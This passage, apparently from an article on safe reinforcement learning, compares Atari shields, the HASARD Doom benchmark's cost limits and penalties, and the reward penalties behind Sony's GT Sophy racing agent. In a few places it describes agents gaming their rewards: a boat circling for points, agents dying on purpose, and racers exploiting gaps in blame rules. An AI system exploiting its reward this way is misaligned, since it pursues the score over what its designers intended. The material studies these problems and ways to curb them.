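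An experiment from a few months before that study gives another reason not to rely on the record. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) tested an earlier version of the shield on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. In Seaquest, it reduced violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell 38 percent, from 11,400 to 7,040. Goodall and Belardinelli still called the performance comparable. In Assault, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. These were also single runs. The best Seaquest score therefore rose thirtyfold with a shield in one experiment and fell by more than a third in another, while the average over five runs hardly changed. The average is the best evidence of the three, and it gives no reason to think that the 2023 shield raises the score in Seaquest.

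### When keeping the rule also earns points

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that shielded agents did well in the five games because scoring points and avoiding violations were suitably aligned, but add that this might not always be true.

The figures for the five games partly support them. In Enduro, agents with fewer crashes almost always had higher best scores, although the scores differ by less than 1 percent. The order is similar in Assault and Seaquest. Kung-Fu Master fits less well, because IQN had the second-fewest violations but the lowest score. Skill may also explain both the scores and the safety, as with the correlation in the 2021 study.

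If safe play earns more points, an agent trained only on points should eventually learn it. The shielded agent could learn this sooner because it received safety labels that the plain agent did not. The agents did not even receive the number of lives left, except where the rule mentioned it. The labels may therefore explain part of the shielded agent's higher scores. The Lagrangian agent received the same labels, and in Assault it also scored more than the plain agent, though much less than the shielded one.

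The second Seaquest rule, from 2026, is harder to reconcile with the idea of alignment because it requires roughly what an earlier rule prohibited. In the earlier study with DreamerV2, Goodall and Belardinelli labelled it unsafe to surface with fewer than six divers while oxygen was plentiful, because this makes the game unnecessarily harder. The player earns a bonus for bringing up six divers at once, and the bonus grows with the oxygen left. An agent that has to surface within two seconds of each rescue can hardly collect six.

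Yet the shields enforced the rule without measurably lowering the score, most likely because these agents had few points to lose. They averaged about 2,440 points, while IQN had reached 34,150 in its best game in 2023, so they may rarely have earned the bonus for six divers anyway. The same rule could lower a stronger player's score much more. In Road Runner, by contrast, an agent that plays the second level better loses fewer points when it stops dying on purpose.

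In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, safety and reward clearly conflict because the robot earns a reward for each goal it reaches but has to drive around hazards to get there. In one of the tasks, agents with lower violation rates also had lower returns. Plain DreamerV3 had a return of 20.6 and a violation rate of 0.188. The Lagrangian agent had a return of 12.7 and a violation rate of 0.034, compared with 7.9 and 0.021 for RECREG and 6.4 and 0.013 for the 2023 shield.

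A shield can also lower the return in a game where safe play scores just as well, if its model of the game is not accurate enough. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this in a miniature version of Pac-Man, with ten runs per method. An agent trained only on reward had a return of 0.989 and kept the safety rule in 40 percent of its episodes. When RECREG was given the exact probabilities of what would happen after each move, the agent kept the rule in 99.7 percent of episodes and had a return of 0.995. When RECREG estimated those probabilities from experience, the agent still kept the rule in 98.4 percent of episodes, but its return fell to 0.063.

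## Doom and Gran Turismo: a limit on harm and a tuned penalty compared

The shooting game Doom and the racing game Gran Turismo are much richer than Atari games, and researchers have handled safety in them differently. HASARD, a 2025 benchmark that runs on the Doom engine, sets a limit on harm, which it counts separately from reward. GT Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI presented in 2022, learned from a reward that included penalties for collisions and leaving the track.

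### Six tasks in Doom

HASARD has six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, and in all of them the quickest way to earn reward also does harm. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave and earns reward for every unit of depth. Its cost is the health it loses in falls. In Volcanic Venture, it collects items from platforms surrounded by lava, and the cost is again lost health. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies while neutral characters walk nearby, and each neutral character it kills adds 1 to the cost.

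In the other three tasks, the agent delivers weapons without carrying too much (Armament Burden), picks up health items but not harmful ones (Remedy Rush), or blows up barrels without hurting bystanders or itself (Detonator's Dilemma).

HASARD's designers tested several agents based on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Plain PPO ignores the cost. A second agent loses 1 point of reward per unit of cost, which is a fixed penalty. A third uses a Lagrange multiplier, so training adjusts the penalty to bring the average cost to the limit. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, five times over. On the easiest level they reached these averages:

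| Task | Limit on cost | Plain: reward | Plain: cost | Fixed penalty: reward | Fixed penalty: cost | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.68 | 109.30 | 5.47 | 3.67 | 7.51 | 52.41 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 51.64 | 172.93 | 30.73 | 5.44 | 42.40 | 52.00 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.78 | 52.44 | 28.21 | 6.75 | 36.37 | 5.25 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 78.61 | 41.06 | 68.71 | 24.04 | 29.09 | 5.61 |
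| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 243.42 | 475.62 | 237.72 | 0.69 | 147.24 | 44.96 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 29.67 | 14.28 | 27.60 | 8.45 | 21.49 | 5.62 |

### Where safety was cheap and where it was expensive

Avoiding damage reduces the reward least in Precipice Plunge. Plain PPO leaps straight to the bottom regardless of the damage. An agent that follows the winding path down gets almost as deep, and the reward measures only depth. The agent with the fixed penalty lost only 2 percent of the reward and avoided more than 99 percent of the damage.

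The Lagrangian agent lost 40 percent of the reward in the same cave and was hurt far more often than the agent with the fixed penalty. Its loss therefore came more from poor training than from any real conflict between depth and safety. A version with a PID controller, which steadies the multiplier, lost only 5 percent of the reward and stayed within the limit.

Safety reduced reward the most in Collateral Damage, where the Lagrangian agent lost 63 percent and even the PID version lost 45 percent. An agent that must not hit bystanders probably has to pass up many shots at enemies. With the fixed penalty, the agent lost only 13 percent of its reward, but it still killed 24 neutral characters per episode, almost five times the limit.

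How much reward an agent loses by limiting harm depends on the difficulty of the task. On the hardest level of Precipice Plunge, the pillars move and the drops are larger. Plain PPO earned 487.17 there at a cost of 894.22. The PID version kept its cost to 49.57 but earned only 54.02, which is 89 percent less than plain PPO. On the easiest level, it earned 5 percent less.

In Armament Burden, safety could also raise the score. On the middle level, plain PPO earned a reward of 4.24 with a cost of 99.59, while the agent with the fixed penalty earned 7.59 with a cost of 6.20, even though HASARD describes plain PPO as setting an upper bound on reward. An overloaded agent moves more slowly, and this level adds obstacles that it has to get over. Carrying less was a better way to play, and the penalty seems to have helped the agent learn it.

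### A limit of zero

In a separate test, the designers set the limit to zero and made the game much harsher. Touching lava killed the agent at once, and an agent that picked up too many weapons dropped them all. Because the limit and the game's rules changed together, the results do not isolate the effect of the limit.

The Lagrangian agent almost stopped playing. Its reward in Volcanic Venture fell from 42.40 to 1.15, and in four other tasks it earned 0.15 or less. An agent learns by trying things, and here nearly every early mistake was a violation. The basic update rule makes this worse because costs can't be negative, so when the limit is zero, the rule can raise the penalty but never lower it, however well the agent later behaves.

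Precipice Plunge was again the exception. The Lagrangian agent learned to climb down without falling and earned 194.4, more than it had earned under the looser limit. Plain PPO earned 38.40, because its first leap ended the episode.

Plain PPO did well in Armament Burden, earning 13.97. It received no cost signal, but it learned to leave the heavy weapons alone because an overloaded agent lost everything it was carrying. The designers suggest gradually lowering the limit to zero during training, but they did not test this.

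### The penalties in GT Sophy's reward

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained GT Sophy to play Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. The agent had to beat some of the world's best players on the Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe tracks. It also had to drive fairly, as judged by human stewards.

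The agent earned reward for every metre it advanced along the track, and a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars. It lost reward in six ways:

| Penalty | When it applied | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Off course | Three or more tyres out of bounds | Time off course × speed squared |
| Wall | Contact with a wall | Contact time × speed squared |
| Tyre slip | Tyres sliding in a different direction from where they point | Grows with the amount and angle of slip |
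| Any collision | Contact with another car, whoever caused it | Fixed |
| Rear-end | Hitting a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | Hitting a car from behind or the side on a straight, or colliding in a curve unless the other car ran into the agent from behind | Fixed |

The team multiplied each term by a hand-tuned weight and added the results. Sarthe, the fastest track, needed its own version of the reward. Its off-course penalty grew with speed instead of speed squared, to keep the values from growing too large, and doubled in two difficult chicanes. Sarthe was also the only track with a penalty for unsporting collisions, and it had no penalty for tyre slip.

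Two details of the reward guarded against exploits. The agent earned nothing for progress while off the course, which made cutting corners less attractive. It also lost the bonus for passing a car if it fell back behind that car. Otherwise, it could have passed the same car repeatedly for points, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon.

The off-course penalty made the agent faster as well as safer. In time trials on Maggiore, agents trained with the penalty averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within bounds on 98 percent of laps. Agents trained without it averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within bounds on 90 percent.

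### Too timid and too aggressive

It was much harder to set the penalty for collisions with other cars. With a reward for progress alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect reward without risking a crash. The passing bonus gave the agent a reason to try to pass. At Sarthe, the team then raised the penalty for any contact, and the agent drove very timidly. The extra penalty for unsporting collisions was a way to punish the worst contact without making the agent avoid all contact.

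The team also tried penalising the agent only when it was to blame, which sounds fairer and is closer to what stewards do. The more accurately the researchers tried to model blame, however, the more aggressive the agents became, and stewards and test drivers rejected them. One likely reason is that any formula for blame leaves some harmful contact unpunished, and an agent that gains by contact will learn to exploit the gap. For the final races, Wurman and colleagues went back to penalising every collision, whoever caused it, and added penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. When they removed parts of these penalties in later tests, the agent again became too unsporting for the judges.

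The agent's behaviour depended on its training opponents as well as the weights. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Training against copies of itself did not prepare the agent for human drivers, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than it expects. The agent then runs into the back of the car and is blamed for the collision.

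Stewards can punish a driver by making the car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The game could not assign blame during training, but even if it could, the lost time would have done little to teach GT Sophy to avoid collisions. The agent made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, so a loss 30 seconds after a collision would have counted for only about 4 percent of its size, and the penalty had to come at the moment of contact instead.

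### The two matches of 2021

GT Sophy raced as a team of four cars against four leading Japanese players. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, and the race at Sarthe counted double. On 2 July 2021 the humans won 86–70. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104–52.

The rematch does not show that better penalties made the difference, because between the two events the team also enlarged the neural network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and changed some of the agent's inputs. The changes to the reward were small.

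The winning agent did not drive cleanly throughout either. At Sarthe, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Because the start there was so crowded, the team had tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that test drivers would accept and that did not give up too many places. GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, its leading car collided with a human driver in the first chicane and dropped to last place before recovering to win. In a friendly race straight after, GT Sophy used the more careful starting policy all the way round, with similar results. Although this was only one race, it suggests that the extra aggression gained GT Sophy little.

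### Choosing by committee

Training one racing policy took 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations, so testing a new set of reward weights was slow. Even with the weights fixed, the policy kept changing after its performance had levelled off, getting slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another.

The team therefore saved thousands of policies and chose among them. A program first kept those with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and time off course. The remaining policies went through a set of driving tests, and a committee studied the rankings, plots and videos to pick the most competitive and best-behaved. These raced against each other, and the committee narrowed the field again. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, raced against the last candidates, and the team considered their impressions. The stewards' standard influenced both the revisions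 to the reward and the choice of which policy would race, so no term in the reward had to capture it completely.

Later work has tried to automate the search for a reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) give a language model a written description of the desired driving in Gran Turismo 7, and the model writes several reward functions as code, including the weights. The system trains an agent on each of the most promising ones, and a second model compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. A person then comments on the best agent, and the language model writes new reward functions in response.

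To save training time, the system discards reward functions that disagree with earlier comparisons. It scores each one by

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

where n is the number of earlier comparisons and P the number on which the reward function agrees. A function that agrees on 8 of 10 scores 0.6, and one that agrees on half of them scores 0, no better than chance.

On one track with one car, the resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward function had taken experts and game designers a long time to refine. This approach avoids much of the work of setting weights, but a model and a person still have to judge whether the driving is good.

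GT Sophy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars from the game. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained another successor, described in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, that races at champion level using only a camera view and the car's own sensors. It used the exact positions only in training, to help estimate how well it was doing.

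### What the two numbers mean

A limit of 5 in Collateral Damage means that the agent may kill five neutral characters per episode on average. Anyone can understand that number and object to it. HASARD chose its limits by experiment, to make the tasks challenging but leave some margin for error, and did not derive them from a view about acceptable harm.

A penalty weight is an exchange rate, such as the number of metres of progress that one collision is worth. HASARD's results bear out Achiam's point that a designer cannot tell in advance how much harm a given weight will allow. Its designers trained agents on the easiest level with four different weights:

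| Penalty per unit of cost | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Collateral Damage: reward | Collateral Damage: cost | Precipice Plunge: reward | Precipice Plunge: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 109.61 | 41.34 | 609.65 | 408.35 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 86.67 | 33.23 | 441.61 | 399.14 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 64.79 | 24.60 | 196.93 | 2.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 30.41 | 8.55 | 203.46 | 1.20 |

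The scores differ from those in the main comparison even at a weight of 1, so only comparisons within this table are reliable. At a weight of 2, the agent in Remedy Rush collects nothing, while the one in Collateral Damage still exceeds its limit of 5. In Precipice Plunge, the cost barely changes between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then falls almost to zero.

The Lagrangian agent came much closer to the stated limits, though it rarely met them exactly. Across all six tasks and three levels, its average cost was above the limit in 15 of 18 cases. In 14 of those it was over by less than 15 percent, and in the other it was nearly double the limit. The agent with a fixed penalty of 1 met the limit more often, in 11 cases, but in three of those it earned practically no reward. In the cases where it exceeded the limit, its cost was up to almost five times the limit.

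The two methods also respond differently when an agent improves. Imagine a racing agent with 20 chances to pass per race. Each attempt gains it 30 metres on average, and it either loses 40 metres' worth of reward per collision or has a limit of two collisions per race:

| Chance of a collision per attempt | Fixed penalty: attempts | Fixed penalty: collisions | Limit: attempts | Limit: collisions |
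|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

With the fixed penalty, the clumsy agent never tries to pass, because each attempt would lose it 2 metres on average. The better agent gains 10 metres per attempt, so it tries every time and causes ten collisions. Collisions fall again only when the agent becomes very good. A designer who tuned the penalty weight on the clumsy agent would not expect the rise in collisions halfway through training. Under the limit, the number of collisions stays the same as the agent improves, and it uses its extra skill to pass more often. But the limit also lets the clumsy agent cause two collisions that the penalty would have prevented.

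An experiment in HASARD is consistent with this. After 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, the PID agent earned 6.65. When it split the same number of steps across the three levels, from easiest to hardest, it earned 18.82. Its cost rose only from 3.89 to 4.90, still within the limit of 5.

A limit on collisions might have spared GT Sophy's team some of the tuning, but not the hardest part, which was deciding who was at fault. The Doom engine records who killed a neutral character, whereas Gran Turismo recorded only that two cars had touched, so a limit on contact would also have counted the times another driver ran into the agent. To limit only unfair collisions, the team would have needed the formula for blame that it had tried and abandoned.
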